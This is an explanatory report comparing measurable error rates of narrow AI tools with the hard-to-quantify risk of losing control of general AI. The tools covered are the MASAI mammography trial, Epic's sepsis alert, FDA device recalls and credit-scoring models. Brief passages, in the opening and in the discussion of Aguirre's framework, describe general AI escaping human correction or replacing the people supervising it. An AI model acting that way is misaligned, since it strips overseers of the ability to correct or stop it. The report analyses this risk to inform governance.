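# The risks of narrow AI tools in high-stakes fields compared with the risks of advanced general AI

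## What makes an AI system narrow or general, and how can their risks be compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data or experience how to do a task, rather than following rules written in advance as an ordinary program does. Some AI does only one job. For example, a program that reads mammograms takes in an X-ray image and returns a score for how likely the image is to show cancer. Other AI can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words.

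A narrow AI tool, such as a program that reads scans or scores loan applications, makes mistakes regularly, and people can count them with some effort. The gravest worry about general AI is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. There is no record of such events, so nobody can calculate a rate. A fair comparison needs clear definitions first, and then a measure of harm that fits both kinds of AI.

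### Three kinds of system

A narrow AI tool, such as the mammogram reader, is built and tested for one defined task and has a limited set of possible outputs. A general-purpose model attempts any task a user describes to it. One example is OpenAI's GPT-5, a large language model (a model that learned from huge amounts of text).

A highly capable general system would match or exceed experts at most cognitive tasks and could act on its own. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) imagines a research hospital where a single system analyses all incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, designs treatments, manages clinical trials and draws up the staff rota, each at least as well as the hospital's best specialist. Such systems are still partly hypothetical, but general-purpose models already match experts on tests in many fields, and developers increasingly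 let them work for long stretches without a person approving each step.

The line between narrow and general AI is less clear than the labels suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines narrow AI as AI for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and the second part of that definition can cover many systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide generality into five levels: one task, a family of related tasks, several unlike domains, most human cognitive tasks, and all of them. They put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, on the first level, a Waymo driverless car on the second and ChatGPT-3.5 on the third. They were objecting to "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind scheme that sorts systems only into narrow and general. (AGI, or artificial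 general intelligence, usually means AI that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes.

Experts can disagree about whether a system is narrow or general. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt these models to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides. The difference in version explains some of the disagreement, but most of it comes from whether a system is classified by the tasks it learned in training or by the tasks people could adapt it to. Driverless cars are less disputed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes them from its scope as narrow systems, although driving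 involves many tasks.

For safety purposes, predictability is probably the most useful way to distinguish narrow systems from general ones. Aguirre separates a system's scope (the areas it works in), its behaviour (the sorts of thing it does) and its results (the actual outputs). A top chess program produces moves that no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess, so its scope and behaviour are predictable even though its results are not. All three can surprise the makers of a general-purpose model. A tester who knows a system's scope in advance can at least list ways it might fail.

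### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Breadth alone does not make a system dangerous. Aguirre, who wants governments to prohibit full AGI and developers to build controllable tools instead, locates the danger in a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He gives each a working test:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight.
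- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody trained it for and can learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

An AI system that lacks autonomy, generality or intelligence is limited in what it can do. A highly intelligent but narrow system cannot apply its skill in another field. A highly intelligent general system without autonomy has to wait for a person to act on its answers. An autonomous general system that is bad at most tasks will accomplish little. Aguirre argues that only people have had all three properties so far, and that a machine with all three could replace people wholesale. The people replaced would presumably include those supervising the machine.

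He bases a set of risk tiers on this count. A system weak in all three properties would face no special rules. A system with one strong property might need a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. With two, the developer would have to register the training and submit to independent audits. With all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the finished system would need an off switch that nobody could remove.

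DeepMind's scheme, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, also separates performance from generality and grades autonomy on a third axis. Unlike Aguirre, DeepMind does not include autonomy in its definition of AGI.

Five familiar systems come out as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical image reader | Low: a clinician acts on the output | Low | High at its one task, if it matches specialists |
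| Trading program | High: it places orders itself | Low | Varies; a simple bidding bot has little |
| Driverless car | High | Fairly low: the tasks of driving and navigation | Depends on how it compares with a skilled driver |
| Chatbot | Low in plain conversation | High | High in the leading models |
| Autonomous research agent | High | High | High in many fields |

Aguirre grades image classifiers as weak in autonomy, and trading bots and driverless cars as strong in it. He also grades driverless cars as lacking generality. The other entries are based on his tests. His gradings of particular chatbots date from March 2025, and the leading models have advanced since then. He scored GPT-4 as general but below expert level, and OpenAI's newer o3 as expert. The research agent comes closest to having all three properties. An agent here is a model that developers have given tools, memory and a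 way to plan, so that it can pursue a goal with little oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives The AI Scientist-v2 as an example.

The chatbot and the agent may well contain the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model can have very different profiles, depending on its setting and the tools developers build around it. A grading therefore applies only to a particular set-up and no longer holds once somebody adds a tool.

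Counting strong properties ignores where a system acts. AlphaGo and a Waymo car are both narrow and run largely without human help, but if AlphaGo fails, the result is only a lost board game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture the difference with a further dimension, efficacy, which combines how much a system can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on the physical world. They score AlphaGo one out of five and Waymo four. Aguirre partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that an expert virology system should probably sit in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of a chapter of his essay, also warns that being a tool does not make a system safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. Aguirre's three dimensions are a decent guide to how far a failure could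 spread and how hard it would be to contain, but they give very little information about the damage a narrow tool can do inside its own field, which is what matters in a hospital.

### The model and the product around it

Assessing an AI system requires knowing what it includes, and its name is a poor guide to that. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found that writers use "model" and "system" inconsistently. They propose defining a model as the trained numbers, called parameters, together with the architecture that arranges them, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

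Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the difference between an AI system and its underlying model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the system rather than the underlying model, because components the developers had added led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then allowed it back once OpenAI had added disclosures. This remedy applied to the service, but the data may well have remained in the model.

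A product that does only one task may contain a general-purpose model. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) warn that custom packaging can make such a product look purpose-built. They argue that the model's traits, including learned bias and a tendency to produce fluent but unfounded explanations, carry over into every product that contains it.

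This seems right for a police tool that writes summaries of witness statements, but too strong for a product that can only answer yes or no. For example, the medical software company Aidoc has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a product that flags scans with possible rib fractures. The product runs on a foundation model, a broad model that developers adapt to many uses, but its output is a flag, and a tester can compare each flag with what radiologists find.

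Breadth does affect how many products share a fault. In January 2026 Aidoc won FDA clearance for a larger tool on its foundation model, with 11 new uses and three that the agency had cleared before, according to HLTH's *Aidoc Wins FDA Nod for Comprehensive Foundation Model AI* (2026). Ynetnews' report on the clearance describes 14 acute conditions in a single workflow. The product is still a triage tool and narrow by most definitions, but 14 kinds of finding now depend on one model, so a flaw in that model could affect several of them together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems or sites fail at once because they share a model, data or an assumption.

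Regulators find these products harder to examine. The FDA has said that devices using generative AI, which produces new text or images, may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI*. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may not know how that model works. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that the agency intends to look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models.

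### Counting mistakes

Counting a system's mistakes requires ground truth, which is an agreed correct answer, such as a biopsy result for a suspicious mammogram. The error rate is the share of outputs that disagree with the ground truth. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out.

A single error rate can make a useless tool look good, so medical researchers report sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and 10 of them have cancer. A program that clears everybody has an error rate of 1% and a sensitivity of zero. A program that catches 9 of the 10 cancers and raises a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy women has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90% and an error rate of 10%. The second program is obviously better, despite an error rate ten times as high, because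 it finds 9 cancers that the first one misses.

These figures measure how a tool performed when it was tested. Drift is a change in the data or setting after deployment that alters a tool's performance. For example, if a hospital buys new scanners whose images differ slightly from those the program was trained on, the program may miss more cancers even though its software hasn't changed.

Errors are easier to measure in narrow tools than in systems that produce free text, which often has no agreed correct answer. Relins and Birks point out that the developer of a narrow tool has to define the task in advance and collect examples labelled with the right answers, and that training then reduces the gap between the tool's output and those answers. Measuring error is therefore part of building the tool. The developer can also break errors down by age, sex or ethnicity to see which groups they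 affect. None of this guarantees a safe tool, and Relins and Birks cite the record of narrow AI in criminal justice as proof.

### A risk profile in four quantities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk in the standard way, as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Whether a fault is a nuisance or a scandal also depends on how long it goes unnoticed and how much of the harm cannot be repaired, so a fuller risk profile includes all four quantities.

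Some illustrative arithmetic, with figures that describe no real product, shows how they fit together. A tool makes 1,000 decisions a day, and 0.5% of them are harmful errors. That is five a day. Staff notice after 30 days, by which time there have been 150. If a fifth are irreversible, 30 remain after staff have put right everything they can:

1,000 decisions × 0.005 × 30 days × 0.2 = 30 irreversible errors

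Because the quantities multiply, noticing a problem after 3 days instead of 30 prevents as many harmful errors as cutting the tool's error rate to a tenth. But quick detection depends on learning the correct answers, which can take time. For example, a cancer that a program missed may be found only at the patient's next screening. Drift can also raise the error rate. If new scanners tripled it to 1.5%, 30 days would produce 450 harmful errors instead of 150.

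The calculation leaves out severity, so thirty unfair loan refusals and thirty missed cancers both come out as 30. Weighting each error by its severity and calculating an average loss works fairly well for ordinary mistakes, but it goes wrong when one rare failure could outweigh all the others.

If each of the same tool's errors counts as one unit of harm, the tool causes 1,825 units a year. A general system might make only one such error a day, or 365 a year, but also have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster causing 10 million units of harm. (These numbers are invented too.) Its average harm would be 365 plus 10,000, or 10,365 units a year, more than five times that of the tool. But anyone who watched both for ten years would have a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then conclude that the general system was five times safer.

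The result depends on the assumed 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to 1,365 and the general system has the lower average. If it is 1 in 100, the average passes 100,000. Observation is unlikely to settle which figure is right, because ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster. Running 3,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because copies of one model can all fail for the same reason. Narrow tools have the same problem if hundreds of hospitals or trading firms depend on the same one.

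Averaging also assumes that there will be later years in which the losses can even out. An insurer can make up for one terrible year in the others, but a society that had lost the ability to correct its AI systems might not have later years in which to recover. It makes more sense to report the two figures separately, with a measured rate for everyday errors and a range of estimates for the disaster, including the reasons for each estimate.

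## How often do narrow AI tools go wrong in medicine?

Error rates can often be measured in medicine because a biopsy or a later diagnosis shows whether the tool was right. These rates vary widely between tools. In a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, the final decision was wrong for about 16 in every 1,000 women. At one US hospital, about seven in eight alerts from a widely used sepsis tool were false alarms. For most AI devices on the US market, the FDA's public documents don't include a sensitivity figure.

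### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have, and an AI tool reads the results with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 100 people who are ill, the tool catches 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, it clears 9,405 and raises a false alarm for the other 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right:

90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15%

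A tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same tool tests 10,000 people in a specialist clinic where 10% have the disease, it raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are correct.

When a disease is rare, healthy people far outnumber sick people and can set off many false alarms, so a small gain in specificity raises the share of correct alarms more than a large gain in sensitivity. In the first example, perfect sensitivity would add 10 true alarms and raise that share to 17%, while a specificity of 99% would cut the false alarms to 99 and raise it to 48%.

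An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. A person the tool flags has a 15% chance of being ill, up from 1% before the test, and a person it clears has a chance of about 0.1%. How much a false alarm matters depends on what staff do next. A second look at an X-ray takes a radiologist a minute or two, but an unnecessary biopsy is a much bigger burden on the patient.

### The Swedish mammography trial

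The strongest evidence in favour of a narrow medical tool comes from the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images, and the radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the image themselves.

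*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that each group's radiologists found, confirmed by tissue samples. The team had to wait two years to learn what the radiologists had missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

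| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of call-backs that found cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

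Radiologists working with the AI program found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Screening caught 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80.5%, and 262 of the 355 in the control group, a sensitivity of 73.8%. Even with a specificity of 98.5%, most of the women called back did not have cancer, because fewer than 1 woman in 100 had the disease.

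Counting both false alarms and interval cancers, the overall error rate was 1.6% in both groups. None of the benefit shows in this rate, because false alarms outnumbered interval cancers by more than eight to one and hardly differed between the groups. The rate is also slightly too high as a measure of mistakes, because some interval cancers start growing only after the screening.

The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would be missed if only one radiologist read most women's images. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the control group's. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met this standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer, but that difference could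 easily be due to chance.

It is harder to explain why radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening while interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may account for some of these. Others are presumably cancers that would have been found at a later screening and were caught earlier. The rest may be overdiagnosis, the detection of slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

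The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that have not spread into surrounding tissue), which are often suspected of being overdiagnosed. Radiologists using AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If the program mostly led to earlier diagnoses, the AI group should have fewer cancers, and fewer advanced ones, at its next screening.

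These results describe radiologists working with a program, and the program alone would have done worse. It flagged 655 examinations as extremely high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to call those women back unless the finding was obviously false. They called back only 38.9% of them. If they had followed every one of these flags, they would have called back roughly 400 more women, in a group that had 772 false alarms in total. The program also failed to process 342 examinations because of a software fault. These went to ordinary double reading, which would have been harder for a screening service that had already let its second readers go.

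How staff use a program also seems to matter a good deal. Hernström and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, where adding AI to a single reader raised detection by only 4–5% over double reading. They suggest the difference may come from the software, or from letting radiologists see the risk scores and marks while they read.

It is uncertain whether the result would hold elsewhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praised the design but noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and had no data on ethnicity. A US radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) said that American mammograms usually have a single reader. Most of the work saved in Sweden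 came from dropping the second reader, so an American clinic would save much less.

Software also changes faster than researchers can report trial results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that installs Transpara today is probably getting a slightly better program than the one MASAI tested, though nobody has repeated the trial to check.

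Trials of other image-reading tools have also gone well. Sánchez describes one of 685 patients in which software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another, of 900 diabetic patients, a program that looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its readings had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. That specificity means about 93 false alarms per 1,000 people with healthy eyes, compared with about 15 per 1,000 healthy women in MASAI, where a radiologist made the final decision. The comparison is rough because the diseases and tests are different.

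### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom's account from the university's medical centre, reports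 that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. At the standard alert setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, according to the summary of earlier research in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston. In a group of 1,000 patients, these figures would mean nearly 200 alerts, about 23 of them correct, and more than 40 cases of sepsis with no alert.

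Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different ways of deciding who had sepsis and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition close to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. That is generous to Epic, because hospitals buy an alert to learn about patients their staff have not yet noticed, and Epic's test counted alerts about patients staff had already noticed as successes.

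Elsewhere, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Because results vary so much, the average is of little help to any particular hospital.

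Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, about double the share for the old one.

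The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The base rate of sepsis explains part of this. The program had its best AUC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUC was only 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis because it was more than three times as common there.

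Even these figures may overstate the program's accuracy. The clinical definition counts a patient as septic only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the switch, which offers some reassurance. The program also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. For this reason, the study left 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan out of its accuracy figures. The study also did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

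According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### Recalls of AI devices

Studies on the scale of MASAI or the sepsis checks exist for only a few products. For the rest, researchers have studied recalls. Under FDA rules, a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that the agency considers to be in violation of the law (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Companies nearly always recall products voluntarily, and a corrected product can stay in use.

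Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to a delay or loss of function. Companies began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices that reach the market by the same route. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

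Nearly all AI devices take that route, which the FDA calls 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not have to test it prospectively on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, and faults are found sooner in products with more users.

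Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The recall rate was lowest for devices with a clinical study:

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% credible interval) |
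|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None carried out | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

The last column comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between devices. Its figures are for a typical radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no safety reports against it. If the model is right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

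The threefold gap in the raw figures almost disappears in the last column, and the intervals overlap nearly completely. Ren and colleagues write in their abstract that devices with missing information were more likely to be recalled. They base this on a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning a 39% higher rate of recall at any given time, with a credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Because the interval includes 1, there may be no difference. They still count the result as an association because their rule requires only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1.

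Hardware probably explains much of the raw gap. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. The hazard ratio for the combination was 4.45, with an interval (1.92 to 10.66) well above 1. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may be one reason they found a stronger link with missing validation. Ren and colleagues' method is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero, so it could obscure a real effect. Testing a device on patients probably makes a recall less likely, but these two studies can't establish by how much.

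Ren and colleagues also sorted the safety reports about each device by type of problem. Problems of use, such as staff using a device in a way the manufacturer did not expect, were the most common type for recalled devices. They were reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, while software faults were reported for 11 and unexpected output for 10. The hazard ratio for use problems was 3.33, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

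Ren and colleagues' finding suggests that a device which staff struggle to use properly deserves a closer look, but it doesn't show that users caused these recalls. A report of misuse may have nothing to do with the fault that later led to the recall. Chen and colleagues reviewed the causes manufacturers gave for 162 recalls of AI devices and found software design in 68 cases and use error in 2. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37.

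### Why a recall rate is not an error rate

The recall rate in Ren and colleagues' study doesn't measure how often devices gave wrong results, because it counts products rather than outputs. The 4.8% of devices that were recalled could have produced millions of wrong results or hardly any.

Most errors never lead to a recall, and most shouldn't. A mammogram reader with a specificity of 95% gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy women even when it works as the manufacturer promised, so the company has nothing to correct. Conversely, a company may recall a device over an electrical hazard or a labelling mistake even though its readings are accurate. In Lee and colleagues' study, 27 of the 182 recall events concerned physical or biochemical hazards.

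A recall also depends on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it. Hospitals and manufacturers fail to report many problems, so a device with no recalls may be excellent or may have faults that nobody noticed or reported. Recalls show that something went wrong with a product, and their concentration in the first year suggests that companies are releasing some devices before they are ready. However, a hospital cannot use recalls to estimate how often a device it is about to buy will be wrong.

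### Error rates that nobody has measured

Testers can in principle measure how often a narrow tool goes wrong, because its outputs are limited. They can run it on a representative group of patients, establish the correct diagnosis for each, and count the tool's errors. MASAI and the sepsis studies did roughly this.

Few manufacturers have published anything comparable. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public documents for the same 903 devices that Ren and colleagues later studied. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices. Of these studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning that they used existing patient data, 41 were prospective without random assignment, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Only 183 of the 505 devices had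 a published sensitivity, which is a fifth of all 903. Separate results for women and men were available for 145 devices, and results by age group for 117.

Companies may well have some of the missing figures in their files. Manufacturers have little legal incentive to produce or publish them, since 97% of these devices went through the 510(k) route. Hospitals could check the tools themselves, but Wong and colleagues say hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without doing so.

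Cost is an obstacle to measuring how often a tool misses disease. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs around 140 patients who have the disease. If 1% of patients have it, that means testing about 14,000 people. The tester must also follow up the people whom the tool cleared, because the missed cases are among them. In Sweden, a cancer registry made this follow-up much easier, but it still took two years after the last mammogram.

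A result from one hospital may not hold at another. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases than expected, and it would have needed its own count to find out.

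## How do narrow AI tools go wrong in finance?

A lender can't count the good customers its credit-scoring tool turned away, because people who never got a loan never had the chance to repay it. This makes the tool's errors harder to measure than those of a hospital's sepsis alert, since the hospital can eventually count the patients the alert missed. Fraud filters are also easier to check, because customers tend to complain both when a filter blocks a real purchase and when it lets a fraudulent one through. One wrong order from a trading program usually costs very little, but the program can send thousands in a few seconds, and other firms' programs react to them.

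### Credit scoring

A credit-scoring model estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay a loan. The lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above a threshold, so it can refuse somebody who would have repaid or lend to somebody who won't.

*CredWise* (2026) reports both error rates for a model tested on 56,311 loans with known outcomes. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 16,342 of the 47,444 borrowers who did not default (34%) and missed 3,118 of the 8,867 who did (35%). Only 26% of the borrowers it flagged went on to default. If a lender had refused everyone the model flagged, its default rate would have fallen from 15.7% to 9.1%, but it would have turned away nearly three borrowers who did not default for every one who did.

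Refusing some applicants who would have repaid may still make sense for the lender if it avoids enough defaults. Suppose the lender earns $800 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even on an applicant whose chance of default is 800 ÷ 5,800, or about 14%, and on average loses money on anyone riskier. About six in seven applicants just above that threshold would have repaid, and the lender's calculation leaves out the harm that refusal does to them.

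### Refused applicants

In 2012 the US online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans whose outcomes are now known and rejected 337,277 applications, according to *Hidden Tails* (2026). Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. The rejected applications, 86% of the total, have no repayment outcome. If LendingClub had approved every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89%, if none had. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but the repayment records can't narrow it.

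When a lender refuses a loan, it can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since the cancers missed in the Swedish mammography trial were still found later.

Lenders usually test a new model on the applicants they accepted, which makes it look better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check this in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because they had a sample of small loans that a lender had approved at random. Such samples are rare because the lender has to give money to people it expects to default.

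The usual alternative is reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi and colleagues found that it improved scoring models only modestly. They found that correcting the tests helped more than correcting the models, and raised profit by about 8% when a lender used the corrected tests to decide how many applicants to accept.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. Its author had helped publish an earlier correction for the missing outcomes in the same data, but now concludes that the data cannot identify what the correction was meant to fix. The paper also cites work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which repeated retraining with reject inference could raise a model's accuracy while its sensitivity collapsed, so a lender watching only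 the overall error rate would have thought the model was improving.

### Gaps between groups

A credit model can also be wrong more often, or in a different direction, for some groups than for others. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan with no human involvement, and the platform shared all the variables its model used. The study compared the annual return on loans to different groups, which should be about equal if the model judges risk correctly and prices loans to match.

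Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers therefore paid slightly too little for their actual risk, and women slightly too much. The platform withheld its risk scores, so researchers trained a model on the same variables. That model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women.

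Comparing default rates would have been simpler, but it can mislead. A lender might estimate risk perfectly and accept everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most accepted applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second group will default about four times as often, even though the lender applied the same rule to everybody.

The finding about Black borrowers is the opposite of what most critics of lending algorithms would expect, but it comes from one platform, and the profit test covers only people who got a loan. A model could price Black borrowers' loans generously and still refuse too many Black applicants. By contrast, a 2022 mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, as summarised in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), found that machine learning can widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups, although it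 expands credit overall.

Coots and colleagues show that adding race and gender to the model would correct its errors. US fair lending law forbids this, so a lender can know exactly how its model is wrong about a group but be unable to use the most direct fix. Whether a model appears to treat groups equally also depends on the test. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the same share of defaulters in each income group, and a model could easily pass that test but fail the one based on profit.

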